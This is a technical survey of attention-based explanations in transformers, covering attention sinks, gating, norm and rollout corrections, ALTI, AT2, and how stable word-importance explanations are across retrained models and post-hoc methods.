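BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, occurs twice in a typical 128-token input. If attention were split evenly, the two separators would receive about 1.6% of it, but in layers 6 to 10 they receive over half. Early layers focus on the classification token instead, and the last layers focus on full stops and commas. This is consistent with the burrito review, where a full stop tops BERT's attention list.

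Clark and colleagues suggest that an attention head uses separators as a "no-op", a place to put attention when the head's function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. From layer 5 on, the gradients also show that small changes in attention to separators hardly affect BERT's output. Clark and colleagues doubt that separators instead collect a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, because separators give more than 90% of their own attention to separators and so take in little of the text.

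The same thing happens in large language models at the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a 15-billion-parameter model gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token, averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go to some token even when none is useful to that head.

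Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why attention so often goes to the first token. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first one attends only to itself and goes through the same fixed transformation in every prompt. One or two early layers then raise a few coordinates of its vector to extreme values. The next normalisation step scales the whole vector down, leaving little except those coordinates, so different first tokens end up with nearly the same vector. Some heads learn to use this constant vector as their default target. In seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced the extreme values in first position, but rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can be transformed in a similar way, because early heads make them attend mostly to themselves. A heat map of averaged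 attention would therefore shade the start of a prompt heavily, whatever the prompt contained.

Qiu and colleagues removed most of the sink with a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a head's output. They tried several versions of the gate in the 15-billion-parameter model. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

| Gate on the head's output | Attention on the first token (%) | Perplexity |
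|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head, depends on the current token | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads, depends on the current token | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| Separate for each head, same for every input | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| Separate for each head, never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The attention sink nearly disappears only when each head has a gate that can switch it off for a particular token. Sun and colleagues got a similar result in a 7-billion-parameter model, where such a gate cut the share of heads with a strong sink from 46.0% to 4.5% without raising perplexity. They conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate.

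Some current models have this gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes one of them, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 layers keep a running summary of the text and compute no separate weight for each earlier token. Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in their own test models, which have only about a million parameters each, but changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Their failure to reproduce the effect is weak evidence against gating in models thousands of times larger, where two groups have found that it works.

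Sinks also occur outside ordinary transformers. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports them in Mamba, a design without standard attention, based on internal weights that play a similar role. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in language models that write by repeatedly refining a whole text, the sink moves between steps. Researchers disagree about whether sinks serve a function. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work in which the sink carries global information that affects the output.

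Even without a sink, the attention weights in a gated model are not importance scores. If a head puts 90% of its weight on "fresh" but its gate is 0.01, almost nothing from "fresh" gets through. In the best version above, the gates averaged 0.116, so a user who ignored them would overestimate the importance of words in heads that were nearly off.

### Large weights on small vectors

The gate is one example of a factor that attention weights leave out. Another is present in every transformer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token $i$ as

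$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector of token $j$ after the head has transformed it. They measure a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of the whole product $a_{ij}f(x_j)$.

Suppose a head reads a separator and the word "fresh":

| | Weight | Transformed vector | Product | Norm of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
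| "fresh" | 0.2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

The output is (0.84, 1.12), with a norm of 1.4. "Fresh" supplies 71% of it with 20% of the weight.

BERT behaves much like this. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector norm for separators, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Heads that give separators more weight therefore tend to shrink the separators' vectors more. Once the researchers took norms into account, the large contributions of separators, the classification token and punctuation mostly vanished, which supports the no-op reading.

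In BERT, norms also reduce the contribution of common words like "the", an effect that attention weights alone don't show. Common words have shorter transformed vectors (the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its norm was 0.75), but their attention weights are hardly lower (a correlation of 0.06).

In the earlier two-word example, norm-based scores would also rank the words identically in models A and B, without LIME or SHAP. Correcting attention is therefore enough to produce the smoothing, at least in that case.

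### Does a position still stand for its word?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same output in a long text. Suppose the transformed vector of a third token is the average of the first two. Shifting 0.2 of the attention weight from the third token to the other two, 0.1 each, then leaves the output unchanged. The transformed vectors in a BERT-base head span at most 64 dimensions, so such shifts must exist once a text is a little longer than 64 tokens. Most single sentences from SST are shorter than this, but the average Yelp review, at 135 words, is much longer.

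Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output. In their data, this subtraction removes the middle layers' peak at the separators and a sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. But effective weights can be negative, so unlike the original weights, they are not shares of an average.

They also tested whether a token's vector still represents that token after several layers. They trained a linear map from BERT's internal vectors back to the input vectors and checked whether each result was closer to the original token's input vector than to that of any other token in the sentence. For 21,723 tokens from 408 sentences, it usually was, though less often in the later layers.

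A vector can contain much more than the word that can be recovered from it. Using a gradient-based measure, Brunner and colleagues found strong mixing: the original token's share of its vector falls with every layer, although it usually remains the largest single share, and most of the rest comes from nearby words. Even the largest share can be small. If a token supplied 10% of its own vector and 50 others supplied 1.8% each, it would rank first even though the others supplied 90% in total. Anyone who reads last-layer attention as word importance credits that whole mixture to the one word at the position.

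### Tracing weights back to the input

To trace the final vector back to the input words, one has to combine the layers. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), does this with the weights alone. A transformer adds each layer's attention output to the vector that was there before, a shortcut known as the residual connection. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, assumes that the shortcut and the attention count equally, and multiplies the resulting tables:

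$$\hat A^{(l)}=0.5\,A^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}.$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the averaged table for layer $l$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each token keeping its own vector. The row of $R$ for the classification token holds the scores.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good". In layer 1, "good" attends only to "not", while "not" and the classification token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the classification token gives "good" a weight of 0.8 and "not" 0.2, so last-layer attention ranks "good" first. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the classification token itself, 0.4 to the position of "good" and 0.1 to that of "not". But after layer 1, half of the content at the position of "good" comes from "not". The final scores are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for "good" and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for "not", so rollout ranks "not" first.

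Rollout corrects for mixing but ignores the vectors, so weight on a separator counts in full even when the separator contributes little. Rollout also assumes an equal split between shortcut and attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads, which need not match how the hidden states change. Rollout did poorly on a model that generates text, a type of model it was not designed for. *AtMan* (2023) reports that it had a mean average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and records the effect on the output.

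Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, combine the product of tables with the vectors. Their method, ALTI, has four steps:

1. Write the output $y_i$ of each attention block, including the shortcut and the normalisation, as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each input token, plus a constant.
2. Measure the distance between each of these vectors and $y_i$, adding up the absolute differences over all coordinates.
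3. Turn closeness into a share of the output. Vectors further from $y_i$ than $y_i$ is from zero get nothing:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}.$$

4. Multiply the tables of shares from all layers, as in rollout.

The distance accounts for direction, which a norm ignores. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (2, 2), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the constant is zero. The second and third cancel, so the output is (2, 2). Yet their norms are 3 each, which ranks them above the first token, whose norm is 2.83. ALTI gives the three tokens 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The zero is debatable, because without the third token the output would be (2, 5). ALTI can therefore give a score of zero to a token that changes the output a great deal by pulling against it.

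Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores on BERT by erasing tokens. Comprehensiveness summarises how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so a higher value suggests a more faithful ranking. GlobEnc, from Modarressi and colleagues, applies rollout to norm-based contributions.

| Method | SST | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 |
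| Globenc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 |

A second table in the paper lists ALTI's Yelp score as 0.221, still about twice the others' scores. Much of the gain comes from using distances. Using Euclidean length for both, Ferrando and colleagues got an SST score of 0.300 with distances and 0.134 with plain norms. ALTI's lead was smaller on the opposite test, which keeps only the top tokens, and on Yelp it only tied with one version of integrated gradients. ALTI also stops before the final classifier, so it can't show which class a word supports.

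### When a corrected signal stops being built-in

An attention weight is built-in, and so is the vector $a_{ij}f(x_j)$, because the layer adds up exactly these vectors. To reduce each vector to a single number, we have to choose a method that isn't part of the network, and the three-token example shows that this choice can reverse a ranking. We also have to choose how to combine layers, since BERT doesn't compute the table $R$.

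Drawing the line there seems reasonable, though norm-based scores are a borderline case. Rollout and ALTI are post-hoc methods that work from the model's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of image models, puts more weight on how closely a method follows the network's own computation, and treats rollout as closer to it than gradient-based methods.

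These corrections lack implementation invariance, so corrected attention is not guaranteed to give similar importance scores across models. Ferrando and colleagues tested only transformers, so it is unknown whether ALTI would bring BERT's top words closer to an SVM's.

### Training a model to use fewer connections

Another approach is to change the model so that fewer attention weights need explaining. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained language models and added an on/off switch for every pair of tokens in every head. They then trained the models further to minimise the expected number of switches left on, while keeping prediction loss close to its original value.

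| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Connections left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target. GPT-2 processed 64-token texts, so an average head kept fewer than ten connections per text. Because the switches don't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, a head can also output nothing, which should remove one reason for an attention sink.

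The models became easier to trace. In a task where GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in the prompt, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 before. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", 5 heads carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

Most connections in the original models were therefore dispensable, at least after retraining, and a heat map of their raw weights would have shown many connections that the task didn't require. But Draye and colleagues did not score words or delete them to check a ranking, and they caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. In the earlier LSTM experiments, sparse attention was usually a poor guide to which words mattered, and it could be here too. The retrained model also differs from the original, so its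 connections may not explain the original's predictions.

### Learning which heads to trust

The more direct evidence for a usable signal comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, leaves the language model alone and learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_h(s),$$

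where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For example, let one head give the number "21" a weight of 0.3 and another give a comma 0.6, with no other weight on either. A plain average puts the comma first, at 0.30 to 0.15. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, "21" wins by 0.27 to 0.06.

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random halves of the source text from the model and recorded how the probability of its original answer changed. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. With 2,000 examples and 32 random deletions for each, this took about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of a single run. The main alternative, which fits a separate linear model for each answer much like LIME, needed at least 32 runs per answer to do as well.

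AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. It predicted the effect of removing text about as well as separate linear models fitted using many deletions, and consistently better than gradients or averaged attention. On Phi-3.5-mini, averaged attention did quite badly while AT2 still worked. Coefficients learned from general instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself. In another test, keeping only the passages AT2 scored highest improved the models' answers to questions that draw on two documents.

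AT2 uses raw attention weights, without norms or rollout, so the mixing of information between words can't have destroyed the signal in these models. The signal was spread unevenly over the heads, and averaging them obscured it. The test favours AT2 because it measures the effect of deletions and AT2 learns from deletions, but AT2 had not seen the test examples during training.

AT2 uses attention weights when applied, but deletions determine its coefficients. Its scores are therefore no longer built-in and should behave more like LIME's when one compares models. Newer designs may make AT2 harder to apply. In a model like Kimi K3, it could use ordinary attention weights from only 24 of the 93 layers, and it would have to account for the gates in those layers.

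## Retrained copies of the same transformer

Lai and colleagues trained only one copy of each model. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured how much post-hoc importance varies between copies. They trained the same transformer classifier twice, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights in its last layers, and compared the words ranked most important in each text.

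### Two trained copies

The models classified the sentiment of texts in three datasets (financial headlines, SST sentences and IMDB film reviews) and sorted the short biographies in a fourth into 28 professions. Each classifier started with a pretrained encoder, a transformer that turns every token into a vector. Two new layers, the classification head, turned the average of these vectors into a prediction. The encoders were BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. Both copies of a classifier started from the same pretrained encoder, and training changed at most the last two layers of that encoder.

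The two copies gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the test texts, depending on the dataset and encoder. Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only for those texts, because the scores explain the predicted label, and reasons for "positive" are not comparable with reasons for "negative". Similar accuracy would not have guaranteed matching labels. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two training runs that both reach 60% accuracy but share only 20% of their predictions.

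The comparison covered the top 25% of tokens in each text. Two random lists of that length have a Jaccard similarity of about 14%, because on average they share 1/16 of the text's tokens and together contain 7/16. In one SST sentence, which begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn", the plain-gradient lists for the two copies have six tokens each but share only "at" and "yarn", a similarity of 2/10, or 20%. Both copies still classify the sentence as positive. For another sentence, the two lists are identical.

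The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and encoder. Its last two columns are for a control model with an untrained head.

| Method | Two trained copies (%) | Trained and untrained head (%) | Combinations where the two figures are within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
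| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 68% share about 81% of their tokens, and two with a similarity of 56% share about 72%. So when only the random initialization changed, about 19% to 28% of the top tokens changed too. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did not raise the agreement. But Zafar and colleagues used only 10 noisy copies per text, while Smilkov and colleagues had found that maps for images stabilize at about 50, so averaging over more copies might have helped.

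The encoder made a bigger difference than the method. With integrated gradients, the average over the four datasets was 40% for RoBERTa and 74% for DistilBERT. The methods' overall averages differed by much less.

Zafar and colleagues describe the two copies as almost functionally equivalent and present the comparison as a test of implementation invariance. But identical functions always have identical gradients, so different gradients prove that the copies compute different functions, even when their predicted labels match. One likely cause, which the paper also suggests, is redundancy in the text. If a review praises a film in several ways, one copy may rely more on "moving" and the other on "superb", in which case faithful explanations of the two copies should differ.

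### The untrained head

For the control, Zafar and colleagues took the first trained classifier, kept its encoder and gave its head new random weights. If a method's top words reflect what the head has learned, they should agree much more between two trained copies than between a trained and an untrained model. Only Kernel SHAP clearly showed this difference, with 65% agreement between trained copies and 29% when one head was untrained. With plain gradients, agreement was just as high when one head was untrained. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, plain gradients gave the same eight tokens for the trained and the untrained model, including a comma and a full stop.

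High similarity can therefore be a fault. A method that depended only on the text would score 100% in both columns of the table, and the fault would be visible only in the second. Plain gradients score 68% and 69%, which suggests that most of the agreement comes from something other than the trained head, though the 68% alone would suggest a fairly stable method.

One such source is the encoder, which is nearly identical in all three models. The text passes forward through it and the gradients pass back, which inflates the similarity in both columns. Two classifiers with separately pretrained encoders might agree less.

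The "untrained" model also keeps any changes that training made to the encoder. Half of the film reviews are positive, so a model with no information about sentiment should be right about half the time. With an untrained head, the DistilBERT model was right only 20% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 80% of the time. Its encoder evidently still separated positive from negative reviews, and the random head happened to attach the wrong labels.

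Such reversals may explain part of Kernel SHAP's low figure. Zafar and colleagues reduced each token's gradient to the length of a vector, which has no sign, but they seem to have ranked tokens by their signed Kernel SHAP scores. If a random head reverses the labels, words that supported "positive" now count against it, so the SHAP ranking reverses, while the gradient lengths can stay the same. Ranking the tokens by absolute SHAP value, as Lai and colleagues did in 2019, would show how much of the gap between 65% and 29% remains.

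Kernel SHAP's results also include an exception for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the trained model agreed with the untrained one at 85% but with the other trained copy at only 50%. That untrained model seems to have given every review the same label, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Excluding it lowers Kernel SHAP's average agreement with untrained heads from 29% to 25%.

Zafar and colleagues also deleted tokens in order of importance until the predicted label changed. For BERT on SST, this took an average of 22% of the tokens in Kernel SHAP's order and 61% in a random order. With an untrained head, the figures were 26% and 49%. Zafar and colleagues count this as a second failure, because the methods beat random orders even on an untrained model. This seems too strict, because an untrained network still computes some function of its input, and a faithful method should find the words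 that function depends on.

### Randomised image models

The idea of the control comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each method's heat map with the original. The plain gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random.

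In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so a network could learn them only by memorising individual images. Guided Backpropagation's maps for a network trained this way still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The team compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. The detector's outlines would be the same for every network, so they couldn't help anyone find a fault in a particular network.

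Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, similar to the one for text. The ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar after randomisation, and the outline of a bird remained visible. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Much of the similarity arises because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself.

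Later work has found weaknesses in these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. When each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity can stay misleadingly high when only the upper layers are random, because the lower layers still carry the structure of the input. The same objection applies to the text control, which randomises only the head.

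The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image transformer with a built-in importance map. After randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the most important tenths of the two maps had an overlap of 0.109, about what chance would give. Two smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of what they highlight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

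*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from text in which the cause of the unwanted similarity is clear. The paper examines input marginalisation, which replaces a word with BERT's most likely suggestions, averages the classifier's outputs weighted by the probability of each suggestion, and records the change from the original output. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 given the other words. Nearly all of the weight therefore falls on "hot", and the classifier's average probability can differ from the original by at most 0.0003, for any classifier.

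When Pham and colleagues randomised the last layer of BERT sentiment classifiers, 62% of the scores from this method changed sign, compared with 71% of the scores from deleting each word. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero when they randomised one classifier three times. Filling gaps with likely words makes models look alike, as in the "Hong Kong" example, but here a word can score zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

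### Whole sentences as features

Single tokens may be too small a unit for stable explanations. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests with whole sentences as the features. They used film reviews, medical abstracts from five disease areas, and promotional or neutral Wikipedia articles. For each of the four encoders, they subtracted the similarity of the token lists from the similarity of the sentence lists and took the median over texts. The table shows the range of these medians across the encoders when SHAP removes whole sentences.

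| Dataset | Two trained copies: sentences minus tokens (points) | Trained and untrained head: sentences minus tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 |
| Medical abstracts | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 |

A better method would have positive numbers in the middle column and negative ones on the right. Sentences mostly met this standard on film reviews and medical abstracts, but on Wikipedia articles they lowered agreement in both tests. With BERT on film reviews, the two trained copies had identical top sentences in 53% of reviews, but never had identical token lists. A film review has about ten sentences, so the top quarter is only two or three. Two random pairs out of ten sentences would match about 2% of the time, so 53% is still far above chance.

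The drop in the right-hand column is less impressive. Two pairs of sentences drawn at random from the same ten share no sentence 62% of the time, so their median similarity is zero, while the median for random token lists is about 14%. For short texts, a drop of up to 14 points could therefore come from the shorter lists alone.

Results also depended on the method. With integrated gradients, using sentences usually raised agreement between trained copies, but in 10 of 12 cases it also raised agreement with the untrained model. Some of the apparent gain in stability therefore did not come from the trained head.

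The token results support the suspicion about reversed signs. Under SHAP, the trained and untrained BERT models had no top tokens in common for 8% of film reviews. Random lists from a review of over 200 words would almost always overlap, but reversed rankings could easily have no tokens in common.

Zafar and colleagues also ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text. SHAP samples only some of the possible deletions, so its scores vary from run to run. On film reviews, the sentence lists from different runs overlapped by 62 to 67 percentage points more than the token lists. Since no overlap can exceed 100%, the typical token overlap was at most 38%.

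This is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison of trained copies, where Kernel SHAP's token lists for film reviews had a similarity of 50% to 75%. Two runs on one model should agree at least as well as runs on two different models. The most likely explanation is that the earlier comparison used the same random deletions for both copies. If so, the 65% average excludes the variation that comes from drawing new deletions for each run, and two people who each ran Kernel SHAP separately on their own copy would see less agreement.

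More stable explanations did not clearly help people label texts. Crowdworkers were slightly more accurate with important sentences highlighted than with important tokens highlighted (84% against 80% on film reviews and 65% against 61% on Wikipedia), but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, people who saw no highlights were the most accurate, at 87%.

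### Ten separately pretrained BERTs

Ferrando and colleagues removed the shared encoder from the comparison. They took ten BERT models that other researchers had pretrained from different random starts and fine-tuned each on SST. They then compared the explanations for all 45 pairs of models, using the Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens and Spearman's rho.

On both measures, the models' token scores agreed more under ALTI, which traces each token's contribution through BERT's layers, than under gradient methods, including integrated gradients. The results are plotted without printed values, so only the order of the methods is certain.

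ALTI was more consistent than gradients, even though gradients have implementation invariance and ALTI doesn't, so that guarantee is a poor guide to which method will be more consistent in practice.

The result is also evidence against a general claim that methods using only a model's outputs or gradients are steadier than those using its internal workings. It doesn't show that built-in importance is steadier than post-hoc explanations, because ALTI is itself post-hoc and the comparison did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP.

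Ferrando and colleagues didn't run an untrained control. The control with a random head would not work here, because ALTI ignores the head and would give the trained and untrained models identical scores. A suitable control would randomise the encoder. Without one, it is unclear how much of ALTI's consistency comes from training and how much from the text or BERT's architecture. ALTI performed strongly when the researchers deleted the tokens it ranked highest, which suggests that at least some of the consistency reflects what the models depend on.

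### Why some copies agree more than others

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa, or of its French counterpart CamemBERT, for each task. The copies differed in the order of the training data, the units randomly switched off during training, and the starting weights of the head. The researchers computed LRP scores for texts that all the selected copies classified the same way, then correlated each copy's scores with the average scores of the other copies.

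Their simplest task used ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". The copies agreed almost perfectly, because the name alone decided the class and received nearly all the importance. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The copies still classified every sentence correctly, but the correlation for the second class fell to about 0.7, because its sentences had no decisive word to highlight.

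A correlation of 0.7 is still well above the zero expected from random scores. On average, words near the beginning, the end or the replaced word scored slightly higher, although none of them identified the class. Position could also be part of what trained and untrained models share. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared ten training runs and found that plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most settings.

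On real texts, Loncour and colleagues found more stable explanations for abstracts in astrophysics and number theory than for French press articles that the models sorted into news and opinion. They suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, though the articles are also longer and in another language. These results fit the idea that retrained copies agree when one word determines the answer and diverge when many words could. A figure for a method's stability, such as 68% for plain gradients, therefore depends heavily on the texts.

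Averaged attention can look stable largely because fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) averaged the attention that each token received over all heads and layers, and compared five models fine-tuned on SST from different seeds. The order of neighbouring tokens was unstable for only 14.5% of pairs. With random noise added to the weights instead, about twenty times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, this rose to 88%. The test used only ten sentences, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

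### Agreement across large language models

Pretraining a large language model repeatedly is expensive, but researchers can compare existing models. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 open models with up to 117 billion parameters. They multiplied each attention weight by the norm of the vector it scales, then averaged over heads and attending positions. This gives each token one score for how much the model uses it when processing a document. They removed the average effect of position before comparing the models' scores by Spearman's rho.

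| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of a 410-million-parameter model, different pretraining seeds | 0.90 |
| Models from different laboratories, with different data and tokenizers | 0.76 |
| One model and the average of the other 66 | 0.87 |
| One model and the average of the others on a different document | 0.02 |

The first row gives the kind of baseline that the 2019 study lacked. Unrelated models agreed almost as well as retrained copies of the same small model, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the copies were scored on longer stretches of text. Removing punctuation raised the agreement slightly, so shared attention to punctuation doesn't explain it.

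For 16 of the models, Maiorca and colleagues also measured importance with gradients. Each model's gradient scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the average of the others, compared with 0.86 for attention without the norms. Attention, the built-in signal, therefore made the models look more alike than gradients, the post-hoc one, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in 2019. The reversal may partly reflect their rough approximation of the gradients. The scores also describe how a model processes a whole document, whereas Lai and colleagues explained single classifications, and all of these models were trained on the same task, predicting text.

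The comparison includes models early in training, which are close to an untrained control. At that stage, the agreement between model families was near zero. It rose only once a model predicted text better than a simple rule based on the preceding token, so it depended on what the models had learned. Some of the agreement remained without meaningful text. Within one family of models, the correlation was 0.83 on real documents, 0.72 with the words shuffled and 0.60 on random tokens.

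Maiorca and colleagues proved that if two models make similar next-token predictions, even after small changes to the input, and neither model's function bends too sharply, then their gradients distribute influence over the tokens in similar ways. The condition on sharp bends rules out cases like the earlier sine wave. The proof does not cover attention, but in one small model, the attention and gradient rankings had an average correlation of 0.64.

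## Several post-hoc methods applied to one model

Smoothing could also mean that post-hoc methods converge on one explanation of a given model. Lai and colleagues (2019) found no consistent sign of this, but they used only two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP. Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared five in *Order in the Court* (2021) and published an extended version in 2022.

### Five methods on two networks

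Neely and colleagues applied five post-hoc methods to a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two procedures for estimating Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Two of the five datasets contain single texts (SST sentences and IMDB film reviews), and the other three contain pairs. In MNLI and SNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora whether two questions are duplicates. The researchers trained three copies of each network per dataset, explained 500 test examples for each copy, and compared the rankings of all the words using Kendall's tau.

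The bottom row of the table gives the averages they report. The other rows average their printed correlations for each dataset.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: post-hoc methods with each other | BiLSTM: post-hoc methods with attention | DistilBERT: post-hoc methods with each other | DistilBERT: post-hoc methods with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SST | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
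| MNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All five | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The BiLSTM, the simpler model, was the only one in which the post-hoc methods agreed with each other more than with attention on average. A tau of 0.43 means two methods put about 71% of word pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.11 means about 55%, compared with 50% for random rankings. Even in the BiLSTM, the post-hoc methods agreed strongly with each other only on single texts, and on SNLI they agreed slightly more with attention than with each other.

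The two attention columns measure different things. Neely and colleagues used raw attention weights for the BiLSTM but attention rollout, which is itself a post-hoc method, for DistilBERT. Training with equal weights on all positions changed the BiLSTM's accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, whereas DistilBERT lost 18 points on MNLI. Since the BiLSTM performed about as well without its learned attention weights, there was little reason to expect post-hoc methods to match them.

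### Counting nearly the same method twice

The averages leave out two pairs of methods that share most of their calculation and tend to agree for that reason alone. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. In the BiLSTM, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP had a tau of 0.97 on SST. In DistilBERT, the two pairs averaged 0.48 and 0.52, far above any unrelated pair.

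Including these pairs would raise the averages from 0.43 to 0.50 for the BiLSTM and from 0.11 to 0.19 for DistilBERT. The second change matters because 0.19 is slightly above the 0.17 for attention, so the post-hoc methods would seem to agree with each other more than with attention in both networks. Leaving the pairs out is the better choice, since anyone could raise the average by adding more variants of one method. The published averages have a weaker form of this problem because they still include both SHAP variants, so the comparison of integrated gradients with DeepLIFT in effect counts four times.

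Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, yet the tau between them averaged only 0.09 in DistilBERT, compared with 0.47 in the BiLSTM. Neely and colleagues conclude that users can't treat the two as interchangeable. The result seems to justify the stronger conclusion that at least one method estimates Shapley values poorly for DistilBERT, because a model's Shapley values are unique for a fixed baseline.

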